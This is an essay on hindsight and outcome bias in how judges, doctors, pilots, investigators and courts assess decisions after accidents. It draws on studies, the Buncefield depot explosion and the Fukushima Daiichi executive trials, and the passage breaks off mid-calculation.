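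Participants had earlier rated statements about free will, such as "People always have the ability to do otherwise". Bankruptcy lowered the plan's rating by 1.79 points among those with relatively strong beliefs in free will and by 0.95 points among those with relatively weak beliefs. Strohmaier and colleagues used these beliefs as a rough measure of the wish to blame and punish, and they suggest that people may blame first and then revise their view of the plan to match. In a second study, 1,002 specialists from around the world showed the same biases, which were again stronger among believers in free will.

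Auditors face similar reviews when a company they approved collapses. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) starts from evidence that judges overestimate the likelihood that an auditor failed to take due care.

### Rulings on police searches

American police usually need "probable cause" to search a car, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A judge may rule on this before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude what the officer found. The legal test is the same both times, so the two kinds of ruling allow a natural comparison between foresight and hindsight.

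In one experiment that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, a police officer outside a rock concert smells what he thinks is burnt methamphetamine coming from a parked car. He has smelled the drug once before, at a training session several years earlier. Through the window he sees eye drops, a map and empty beer cans. In the foresight condition, he telephones a judge for a warrant to search the boot. In the hindsight condition, he has already searched it and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that day.

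Judges found probable cause at similar rates in the foresight condition (23.9%) and the hindsight condition (27.7%), and the difference was not statistically significant. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reported three experiments with 900 state and federal judges, whose rulings were again similar in foresight and hindsight, though there were signs that hindsight clouded their thinking in other ways.

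One explanation in *Blinking on the Bench* is that trial judges know the rules governing searches well, and that the complexity of these rules makes them wary of trusting a first impression. Judges had no such rules to follow in the prisoner's case. The type of question may also matter, since judges had to make a ruling in the search case and a prediction in the prisoner's case.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that careful thought does not protect people from hindsight bias. They attribute the bias to people's attempts to make sense of an outcome, and note that it disappears when people are too busy to look for an explanation. If they are right, a long inquiry might strengthen the bias. The two views are compatible if the rules on searches work by directing attention to specific facts, such as what the officer smelled, and away from how the case ended.

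The result may have other explanations. Judges who hear requests to exclude evidence always know that the police found something, so they get regular practice in setting that knowledge aside. The outcome also vindicated the officer, and hindsight bias is usually stronger after bad outcomes, according to the research review *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014). Judges may therefore not be as resistant when they review a disaster under a loose standard such as reasonable care.

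### Doctors and pilots

Doctors often review each other's work, and researchers have tested them with cases that differ only in the patient's outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. The proportion of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

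Every anaesthetist knew of some injury, so the study cannot show how they would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included that comparison in *Using case vignettes*. In their study, 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners each rated the care in four cases. For each case, they learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The table gives the results for three of the cases.

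| | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain: doctors who thought the care adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Abdominal pain: average estimated risk of a bad outcome | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma: doctors who thought the care adequate | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Trauma: average estimated risk of a bad outcome | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain: doctors who thought the care adequate | 24% | 8% | 5% |
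| Chest pain: average estimated risk of a bad outcome | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

A group told no outcome lets us separate blame for failure from credit for success. In the abdominal case, where the researchers had classed the care as good, almost the whole gap between the good-outcome and bad-outcome groups came from doctors judging the care more harshly when the patient did badly. In the chest pain case, where the researchers had classed the care as poor, most of the gap came from doctors being more forgiving when the patient did well. Compared with being told no outcome, being told of a bad one multiplied the odds implied by the average risk estimate by 1.6 to 2.7, similar to the doubling among Fischhoff's students.

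The fourth case was a patient with a headache who had received excellent care. The outcome made no significant difference to the ratings or the estimated risk, which stayed between 6.6% and 8.0%. Plaum and colleagues took their cases from an earlier American study, which found the same. A bad outcome may therefore not change how people judge an obviously sound decision, although the evidence comes from a single case used in both studies.

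A reviewer's written reasons may not reveal the bias. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 Dutch supervisors to mark trainee doctors on a ten-point scale where 6 is a pass. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee makes the same omission in both versions of the case, but the patient recovers in one and gets worse because of a clot in the other. Across six such cases, the average mark fell from 6.26 after a good outcome to 5.25 after a bad one, which is a drop from a pass to a fail for the same work. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's diagnostic process. Supervisors who knew of a bad outcome made more criticisms, and a later reader would take these for an ordinary review of the process.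 Writing the comments did not change the marks when the supervisors scored the cases again.

Pilots' choices resemble shutdown decisions more closely, because pilots often have to decide whether to continue or break off. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which Martins and colleagues gave 60 pilots four scenarios. In one, the crew continues an approach although the radar shows heavy rain ahead, and either lands safely or hits a downdraught that forces an emergency manoeuvre. After bad outcomes, pilots rated the decisions as worse and riskier, and said they would be less likely to do the same. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command were just as affected as the others, although a sample of 60 could easily miss a moderate difference.

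### People who investigate accidents

*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing accident investigators. Its 212 participants included 41 people with expertise in patient safety or in investigating incidents. Thirty of those 41 had a clinical background and had each completed at least ten investigations. Everyone read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation. One incident ended in little or no harm to the patient, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending.

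The experts held staff less responsible than the public did. They also chose stronger recommendations, meaning changes to systems and equipment rather than reminders and retraining. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without eliminating it. However, experts seem only to have started from a lower level on punitive recommendations. The share of people choosing at least one rose by nine or ten points in both groups, from 14.6% after little or no harm to 24.4% after a death among experts, and from 25% to 34% among the public. The experts' increase was from six people to ten, so the study cannot settle whether they are less biased.

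Participants thought the incidents about equally avoidable whatever happened to the patient. They thought it more important to investigate when the patient died, with the average rating rising from 4.09 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. However, they all received a finished account of what had gone wrong, while investigators in a real inquiry have to put that account together themselves, already knowing the outcome.

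### How hindsight enters an inquiry: Buncefield

Richard Booth, a safety specialist and emeritus professor at Aston University, argues that hindsight bias distorted both the inquiry into the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005 and the prosecution of Total, the oil company responsible for safety there. By his account, 250,000 litres of petrol escaped from a tank because its automatic gauge had stuck and a separate switch meant to cut off the supply didn't work. The night supervisor, misled by an error in the day shift's log, thought a slower pipeline was filling the tank.

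Investigators usually begin with the parts that failed and look for documents about them. This is sensible, but the resulting file can make those parts seem to have been the depot's main concern. People can also quote selectively from a single document. The prosecution argued that safety audits had been critical of the depot and that its managers had not taken the findings seriously. Booth says that the audits were generally positive and that managers acted on them, but that the audits did not look closely enough at daily operations. An inquiry that quotes only the criticisms will miss this weakness, which Booth thinks the prosecution obscured.

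Warnings also seem clearer once an investigator has separated them from the other demands on staff at the time. Depot managers were rushing to finish a safety report for the regulator while dealing with an emergency at another Total site. The night supervisor had several other jobs to do and could have noticed the stuck gauge only by watching the tank's level. Booth complains that hindsight leads people to assume that staff should have spent all their time on whatever later proved critical. This kind of selective citation is common enough in journalism that *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting passages that bias news readers, lists quoting early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty of the time as a sign of hindsight bias.

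A disaster can look much less predictable when the warning signs are shown among the irrelevant information that surrounded them at the time. Gordon describes an exercise in which trainee Israeli intelligence officers receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Year after year, the trainees fail to predict an attack. Gordon heard this from former members of the intelligence corps, so the evidence is anecdotal. The disguise may also remove context that an experienced analyst would have used.

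The investigator then has to choose a counterfactual, an account of what people should have done instead. Once the fault is known, the cheapest remedy is usually a precaution aimed at that fault. At Buncefield, the cut-off switch needed a padlock as a balancing weight, but the engineers who installed it thought the padlock was an optional security feature. A realistic test with the switch in place would have exposed the problem, but everyone involved had thought it enough to test such switches after removing them from the tank. Before the accident, nobody knew which device had a hidden defect, so a fair comparison should include the cost of testing all comparable equipment just as thoroughly.

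Claims about what an earlier shutdown would have achieved need similar care. The spark that ignited the petrol vapour came from a fire pump, which started when someone belatedly activated the emergency shutdown. Shutting down before the tank overflowed would have prevented the explosion, but shutting down only slightly earlier might have caused it sooner.

Booth's critique is useful but partisan. Total engaged him as an expert for the court case, a fact he discloses and asks readers to bear in mind. He offers no comparison with judgments made in foresight, such as the opinions of engineers who read the depot's records without knowing about the explosion. In a reply to his article, a reader argues that an accusation of hindsight bias can itself be biased, and that anyone who makes one should explain how the bias arose.

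Booth is most convincing about the size of the explosion. He says that before 2005 the major oil companies thought the worst result of an overflow would be a fire inside the wall around the tank, and that the regulator accepted this. The official investigation board's 2008 report also stated that nobody had considered a major explosion realistically credible. That supports Booth's criticism of the prosecution, which argued that Total should have foreseen one, but it also suggests that the board had not forgotten how things looked beforehand.

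His argument about the overflow is much weaker. The risk of a large petrol fire is reason enough to prevent an overflow, and Booth acknowledges that the regulator's guidance appeared to class one as a major accident hazard. The control-room supervisors already knew that the gauge was unreliable, and poor shift handovers had contributed to many earlier accidents in the industry. Total could reasonably have failed to foresee the explosion and still have had good reason to fix the gauge, so, as with the German judges, much depends on whether the question is about the exact disaster or a broader kind of harm.

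## When is the outcome fair evidence about the decision?

The outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer does not know everything the decision-maker knew and did, and when bad decisions are more likely than good ones to lead to harm. Both conditions often hold in real inquiries, because records have gaps, people under investigation have reasons to keep quiet, and careless operators have more accidents. A reviewer who thinks worse of a manager after an accident may therefore be reasoning correctly, and some of what psychologists have measured as bias may not be bias.

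Baron and Hershey made this point themselves, distinguishing actor information, which only the decision-maker had, from joint information, which the reviewer has too. They stated the odds of the heart operation so that the students would have no actor information to guess at. They think a reviewer who knows only the outcome can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident came from a bad decision. Hershey and Baron wrote in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) that the outcome is a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision-maker had, or should have had, more information than the reviewer.

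### Careful and careless operators

Imagine an industry with 1,000 operators. Half of them are careful and have a 1% chance of an accident each year, and the other half are careless and have a 5% chance. In an average year, the careful operators have five accidents and the careless ones have 25. A reviewer who investigates one of these 30 accidents, and knows nothing else about the operator, should put the chance that it was careless at 25/30, or about 83%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

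P(careless | accident) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two accident rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here it is 5, so the accident multiplies the odds of carelessness by five, from 1:1 to 5:1.

The reviewer should also revise her estimate of the risk this operator was running. Before she hears of the accident, her best estimate is 3%, halfway between the two rates. Afterwards it is about 4.3%. The higher figure is correct given what she now knows, even though the change looks just like hindsight bias.

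An investigator can learn almost nothing about an operator from a year without an accident. The chance that the operator is careless falls only from 50% to 49%, because 95% of careless operators also get through the year unharmed. If someone ignores a warning and no accident follows, that is very weak evidence of good judgment.

The 83% depends heavily on how common carelessness is. If only one operator in ten is careless, careless operators have five accidents in an average year and careful operators have nine, so the chance that the operator under investigation was careless is 36%. The accident is as strong evidence of carelessness as before, but a reviewer who judged every operator that had an accident to be careless would usually be wrong.

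*Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), a reply to Hershey and Baron, argues that they commit a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions cause accidents, an accident must mean there was a bad decision. This criticism is fair against a reviewer who relies on that reasoning alone, but not against one who also considers how often careful people have accidents and how many careful people there are.

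### When the reviewer has the full record

Now suppose the reviewer has the operator's inspection reports, logs and messages, and is 99% sure from them that the operator was careful. The accident still multiplies the odds of carelessness by five, but this only raises them from 1:99 to 5:99, so the probability rises from 1% to just under 5%. If the records had left no doubt that the operator was careful, the accident would not have changed her view, because careful operators have accidents too.

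Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that a reviewer may use an accident to judge what a defendant knew if the defendant was in a position to know about the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal it. He calls this inference the "rational twin" of hindsight bias. He illustrates it with two urns, one with three-quarters red balls and the other with three-quarters black. A coin toss decides which urn to use. An insider draws a ball in private and puts it back, and an outsider should think it equally likely to have been red or black. A second ball, drawn in front of both of them, is red. The urn is now probably the mostly red one, so the outsider should raise her estimate of the chance that the insider also saw a red ball from 50% to 62.5%. In the same way, an accident can be a reason to think that a manager had seen signs of danger. But if the outsider could find out what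 the insider saw, she would not need the second draw.

Sanchirico thinks some of the experiments are hard to interpret because students may have assumed that the decision-maker knew more than they did. In the drawbridge case, they could have supposed that the city knew more about debris because it had been operating the bridge for months. Students who rated the heart operation could have supposed that the physician knew things about this patient beyond the 8% average. Some of the measured effect may therefore be sensible inference, but probably not all of it, because Baron and Hershey's students showed the same bias with a fair roulette wheel.

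The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that the outcome can matter even to a reviewer who has every document, because she may be unsure what they imply. In one of his examples, someone has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write down one step of the calculation. One way gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the exposed person then gets cancer, the first way was almost certainly right. Similarly, if an engineer's report on a cracked pressure vessel is ambiguous, a reviewer who reads it after the vessel has burst can reasonably lean towards the more alarming interpretation.

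Hedden's argument holds for what the evidence really supported, but reviewers must also judge how a reasonable manager would have interpreted it. Suppose a reviewer with months of time and expert help could not tell which interpretation was right until she learned that the vessel had burst. That is a good reason to excuse a manager who had to choose within days. Hedden allows that people may change their estimates by more than the outcome warrants, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

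### Facts and judgments in court

*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that American courts should consider outcomes more often than they do. It begins with *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer approached a car carrying a robbery suspect and shot the driver, who had reached into his coat. The driver was unarmed. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a gun, but other witnesses disputed this. A majority of the appeal court held that the absence of a gun was irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

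By the essay's reasoning, the dissenters had a point, because a man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one. Jurors could use the missing gun to work out what the officer saw and still judge him on what he could have known. Similarly, finding drugs in a car supports an officer's claim to have smelled them, so a judge who completely ignores the find may be discarding relevant evidence.

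The essay separates the facts of a case from the jurors' judgment of those facts. Suppose a father who manages his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6%, and whether he wins does not affect whether a prudent person would make the bet. An outcome also cannot settle whether it is better to pay $1,000,000 for a 25% chance of saving a patient or $50,000 for a 15% chance. In a shutdown case, an accident may be evidence of how large the risk was or what the managers had seen, but not of how much risk was worth accepting to keep the plant open.

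The kind of accident also matters. Surgeons hardly ever leave a sponge inside a patient unless someone has been careless, whereas heart attacks happen after both good and bad surgery. The sponge is therefore stronger evidence of negligence, even if it only causes discomfort and the heart attack kills the patient. In the clearest cases, the legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows a jury to find negligence without proof of a specific careless act, if accidents of that type ordinarily happen because of negligence.

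Larger losses can also be stronger evidence. A financial adviser whose "safe" investment loses 2% may well be competent, but one whose safe investment loses 99% probably isn't. This argument is weaker for industrial accidents, where the damage often depends on the wind or the time of day.

The essay argues that harm can be evidence of carelessness in a particular case, even though every negligence case starts with an injury and most disaster inquiries start with a disaster. Careless drivers are more common among people who collide while changing lanes than among all people who change lanes, and jurors may take this into account, but they should do so only once. A reviewer who begins by assuming that most operators who have accidents are careless has already used the accident as evidence, and she counts it twice if she then holds it against this particular operator.

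### Rewarding results when nobody can see the effort

Economists have a different reason for penalising bad results. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, analysed contracts between a principal, such as a plant's owner, and an agent, such as its manager, when the principal has imperfect information about what the agent does. Effort is unpleasant for the agent, and a fixed salary gives him no financial reason to make an effort. Pay that depends on results gives him a reason, although the results also depend on luck.

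Suppose that taking care reduces the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1% and requires effort that the manager values at $20,000. Care then lowers the penalty he can expect to pay each year by 4% of its amount, so the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to make care worthwhile. Even a careful manager would have a 1% chance each year of having to pay. The owner would have to collect the money even if she were quite sure that the manager had been careful, because otherwise the threat would not work next time. The penalty is there to give managers an incentive, so imposing it does not imply that this manager decided badly.

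Holmstrom assumes that the agent dislikes risk, which makes it costly to punish him for bad luck. Even imperfect information about his effort can therefore improve the contract. The general rule, which economists call the informativeness principle, is that a contract should include every signal that is informative about effort (*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, 2018).

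An owner with a complete and reliable record of a manager's effort has no reason to base the manager's pay on results as well, since results also depend on luck. An inquiry might still favour penalties for bad results as a deterrent, but it should not report on that basis that the decision was careless. Rewarding results also works badly for shutdowns, because their main benefit is preventing accidents, which nobody then sees.

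### What people say they believed beforehand

If the written record is thin, reviewers have to ask witnesses what they thought at the time. In *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005) named one way the answers can go wrong. People show recollection bias if, after a surprising disaster, they rate the future risk no higher than they remember rating it before. A surprise ought to raise the estimate, often by a lot. In one of their later illustrations, someone with very little evidence gives an event a 0.1% chance each year. After it happens once, Bayes' rule raises that estimate to about 9%.

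For *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings* (2017), Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed 910 American adults in autumn 2013. They asked whether the risk of a terrorist attack was higher or lower than people had thought it was before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asked the same about the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The share who answered "the same" or "lower" was 68% for the 2001 attacks and 61% for the bombing. Only 21.5% answered "higher" for both. In earlier samples of students, 57% had answered "the same" or "lower" about the 2001 attacks.

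The surveys cannot show whether people learned too little from the attacks or became much more worried and then remembered having always felt that way. Viscusi and Zeckhauser knew of no surveys from before September 2001 that recorded what people thought at the time.

Some respondents may also have believed that better security had reduced the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that better security could cancel out the increase. The passage of time alone would not. Twelve years without another event would reduce the 9% in their illustration to about 4%, which is still more than 40 times the original figure. But somebody who trusted the new airport checks could honestly answer "lower", so the 68% probably includes people with no bias.

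A witness's claim to have "always thought this could happen" is weak evidence that anyone thought so beforehand. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a forum post, argues that such a memory can be rational. People who are unsure what they thought before the event, and who generally trust their own judgment, should infer from the event that they had probably half expected it. A reviewer still should not treat the memory as independent evidence, because the witness has inferred it from the outcome.

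False memories of this sort can support opposite conclusions. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that people who approved of the old policy, and now remember the risk as always having been high, will see no reason to change the policy. Jurors who think the risk was always high can blame somebody else for ignoring it.

Evidence from before the event is safer. Chicago's airports paid $125,000 for $750 million of insurance before September 2001, and $6.9 million for $150 million of cover afterwards. The price of each dollar of cover rose more than 270-fold. Premiums also depend on how much cover insurers can offer, so the increase doesn't reflect only beliefs about risk, but it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

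### Could the foresight group be wrong?

As Peters noted, the foresight estimates may be the ones that are wrong. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it naive to have thought a major terrorist attack so unlikely before September 2001, given the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the bombings of two American embassies in Africa. They wrote this after the September 2001 attacks, so they may have been showing hindsight bias themselves.

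One disaster cannot show whether the managers or a later reviewer estimated the risk better. A researcher would need to compare many forecasts with what later happened. If managers who put the yearly risk at 1% had accidents in 3% of years, their estimates would be too low, and a reviewer who tripled them would be more accurate. Sanchirico makes the related argument that if jurors infer too little from outcomes about what a defendant knew, hindsight bias may offset that error, and removing the bias could lead to more wrong verdicts.

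However, this is a poor defence of the bias in an individual case, because reviewers would be correcting an industry-wide error by blaming only the managers who had been unlucky. If everyone underestimated a danger, the industry needs a better way of estimating it. A particular manager deserves blame only if he had warnings that others lacked, or if it was his job to check the estimate.

### A test for reviewers

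Before holding an accident against anyone, a reviewer can ask what specific fact she can learn from it, about the risk or about what people knew or did, that she could not learn from the file. Suppose a manager refuses to shut down a plant and a pipe then bursts. The metal at the break is half as thick as last month's inspection report recorded. If corrosion could not have thinned the pipe that quickly, the inspection was faulty, and the reviewer can ask whether the manager had any reason to suspect it.

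The riverside plant is different, because its manager had the engineers' 5% estimate in writing. If the reviewer doubts the estimate, the engineers' calculations will usually be a better guide than a single flood. If she accepts it and the record of the decision is complete, she can learn nothing more about the manager's judgment from the flood.

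## How did courts judge the decision to keep Fukushima Daiichi running?

Japanese courts have mostly excused the executives who kept the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant running before the tsunami of 11 March 2011. A criminal court acquitted three of them, and two higher courts upheld the acquittals. A civil court ordered four executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the award.

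All these judges knew about the disaster, so knowing the outcome cannot by itself explain why they disagreed. One important difference was which precaution they considered. The judges who thought that only shutting down the plant would have prevented the accident demanded strong evidence of danger, while those who found the executives liable thought that waterproofing the plant could have prevented it.

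| Date | Court and case | Result | Main precaution considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Three executives acquitted | Halting the reactors |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' lawsuit | Four executives liable for 13.3 trillion yen | Watertight buildings and equipment |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld | Halting the reactors |
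| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals of the two surviving executives final | Halting the reactors |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' lawsuit | Award cancelled | Halting the reactors |

### What the executives knew

The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level of the local port, and their main power equipment was on ground floors and in basements. A tsunami that flooded this ground could cut off the power needed for cooling, as happened in 2011. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people left the area, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* (2019).

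The Tokyo High Court's judgment in the shareholders' case, published by the Courts of Japan, shows that the highest tsunami water level TEPCO had planned for was 5.7 metres. Some accounts wrongly give this figure as the height of a sea wall.

In July 2002, a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off north-eastern Japan. Its experts thought that an earthquake like the one that caused the great tsunami of 1896 could happen anywhere along a long offshore trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. They put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for a particular stretch. The following March, the Headquarters rated its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

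In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that if such an earthquake struck off Fukushima under the worst conditions for the plant, the water would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and flood the ground around the reactor buildings.

Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, heard this figure on 10 June 2008. Engineers told him that keeping the water out could take a 10-metre wall on top of the 10-metre ground. They said the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but TEPCO would have to adopt it to pass a coming safety review. In July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, learned of this in August. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, attended a meeting in February 2009 where a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about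 14 metres was possible. The plant kept running, and TEPCO built nothing to protect it from a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground.

### The acquittal of 2019

Public prosecutors decided not to charge anyone, but citizens overruled them, as Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama (2020) explain in *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*. In Japan, a panel of 11 citizens can review a decision not to prosecute. If at least eight members vote for charges, and a second review reaches the same result, a court appoints lawyers to prosecute. Two panels voted to charge Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto with negligence causing 13 injuries and 44 deaths, mostly of patients evacuated from a hospital because of the accident. As in the railroad experiment, laypeople were harsher than professionals, though the panels decided only whether to hold a trial.

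The Tokyo District Court first considered what could have prevented the accident. The appointed lawyers mentioned several measures, including a sea wall, but did not prove that TEPCO could have finished them by March 2011. The remaining option was to halt the reactors until the work was complete. The court then asked whether a tsunami above the site's 10-metre ground level had been foreseeable enough to create a duty to halt. It considered TEPCO's responsibility for supplying electricity and the effect a halt would have had on society.

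The court concluded that the 2002 assessment lacked a concrete foundation and that its reliability was in doubt. It held that because the tsunami was not adequately foreseeable, the defendants had no duty to halt the plant and so were not criminally negligent. The judge added that it would be "impossible to operate a nuclear plant" if operators had to predict and prepare for every possible tsunami.

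Johnson and colleagues object that TEPCO had cheaper ways to prevent the accident. It could have moved the emergency power supplies to higher ground or put them in watertight rooms, and protected the seawater pumps better. An executive may have a duty to take such measures even without a duty to shut the plant down. Johnson and colleagues argue that the court made conviction harder by treating shutdown, the most extreme precaution, as the only one.

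That distinction is sound, but the court's question was narrow largely because of how the prosecution argued the case. As the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) later recorded, the appointed lawyers argued that TEPCO should have halted the plant until a sea wall or similar works were complete, not that it could have prevented the accident by completing them.

Johnson and colleagues also rely on hindsight in places. They call the 2011 earthquake a "high-probability event" because large earthquakes and tsunamis had struck the north-eastern coast in 869, 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933. But before the accident, experts disagreed about whether an earthquake like that of 1896 could occur off the Fukushima coast.

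### The 13 trillion yen award

In a separate case, 48 shareholders sued TEPCO's former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen. About 1.6 trillion was for decommissioning, 7.1 trillion for compensating victims and 4.6 trillion for decontamination. The total was more than the four men owned, according to JURIST's *Japan court rules TEPCO executives liable for Fukushima meltdown*. The court held that a fifth director had also failed in his duty, but not until mid-2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

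According to the Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges thought the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable because leading researchers had produced it. They reasoned that operators had to guard against even a remote chance of a nuclear accident because one could ruin the country. They called Muto's decision to ask for another study instead of acting "unforgivable". They found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, and Muto made his decision more than two and a half years before the tsunami.

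The presiding judge had visited the plant in October 2021. One of the shareholders' lawyers suggested the visit might explain the ruling's strong language. Seeing the site can help a judge understand where the equipment stood, but it may also make it harder to set the disaster aside when judging decisions made before it.

### The criminal appeals

The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. According to the Supreme Court's summary, the judges called halting a nuclear plant a "heavy choice", so a duty to halt requires a correspondingly high degree of foreseeability. TEPCO also had a legal duty to supply electricity and could not stop the plant for vague reasons. The executives would have needed grounds to believe that a tsunami could realistically rise above the 10-metre ground level, and the 2002 assessment did not provide them.

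Legal opinion was mixed. Maeda (2023), a law professor, called criminal liability a borderline question in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*, a commentary on the appeal, and observed that more of the press favoured liability after the civil award. But Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, described the final acquittal as the expected result under established Japanese doctrine.

The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final on 5 March 2025, unanimously finding nothing unreasonable in the lower courts' conclusions. Katsumata had died the previous October.

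One of them, Koichi Kusano, added that the prosecution might have done better with a different charge. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 simulation promptly to the government, but it did so only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The government could then have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and Kusano thought that none could have restarted before TEPCO complied. All the reactors at risk might therefore have been shut down when the tsunami came. On this argument, the executives needed only enough evidence to justify a report, which is much less than they would have needed to justify halting the reactors themselves.

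Kusano admitted that the government might not have given the order. Courts have also doubted that government action would have prevented the accident. In June 2022, the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) rejected evacuees' claims for damages from the state, by three votes to one according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. The Tokyo High Court ruled for the state in a later case, in January 2024. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, it held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, because nobody had shown that the state would have prevented the accident by using its powers.

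TEPCO must compensate victims even if it was not at fault, so these awards do not show that its executives were negligent. *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports one such order, made in September 2026 in favour of 103 evacuees.

### The reversal of June 2025

On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the shareholders' award. The court held that the executives needed only to foresee a tsunami slightly higher than the 10-metre ground, but it was much stricter about the strength of the evidence. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* wrongly presents the decision as a finding that nobody could foresee a tsunami as large as the real one.

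The judges reasoned that if the evidence was strong enough to require immediate protection, such a tsunami could come at any time, and nobody could responsibly run the plant during construction. A duty to protect the plant would therefore have required halting it as well. The evidence had to be strong enough to justify a halt to everyone affected, including people who cared more about the effects on daily life and business than about the danger of an accident.

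Those effects would have been large. The same simulation showed flooding at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, so TEPCO would have had to stop both plants. Together they generated the equivalent of about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's service area. TEPCO would have needed the agreement of regulators and local governments, and it would eventually have had to raise prices.

The judges also rejected waterproofing as an alternative. They found that before 2011, engineers normally protected a nuclear plant by keeping water off the site and used watertight rooms only as a supplement. To prepare for a tsunami several metres above ground level, TEPCO would therefore have planned sea walls or breakwaters, which it could not have finished in time.

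The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reported. English-language coverage up to early December 2026 appears to mention no decision on an appeal. One of the shareholders' lawyers, quoted by MarketBeat, argued that the ruling would let everyone escape liability, because predicting earthquakes and tsunamis is still impossible. The High Court had partly answered this point by arguing that, because of the Fukushima disaster, the law should move towards a stricter duty for directors of nuclear operators, based on less specific warnings. It did not apply that stricter duty to decisions made before the disaster.

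### How much evidence does a halt need?

Under the Hand formula, too, a more expensive precaution requires a higher probability of harm. A rough calculation shows how much this matters here. The two plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and according to the High Court's figures, fuel for thermal power stations cost at least 6.3 yen more per kilowatt-hour than nuclear fuel. Replacing the lost electricity would therefore have cost more than 400 billion yen a year. If an accident costs 13.3 trillion yen, a halt is worth this expense only when the yearly probability of an accident is above

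400 billion / 13,300 billion ≈ 3%

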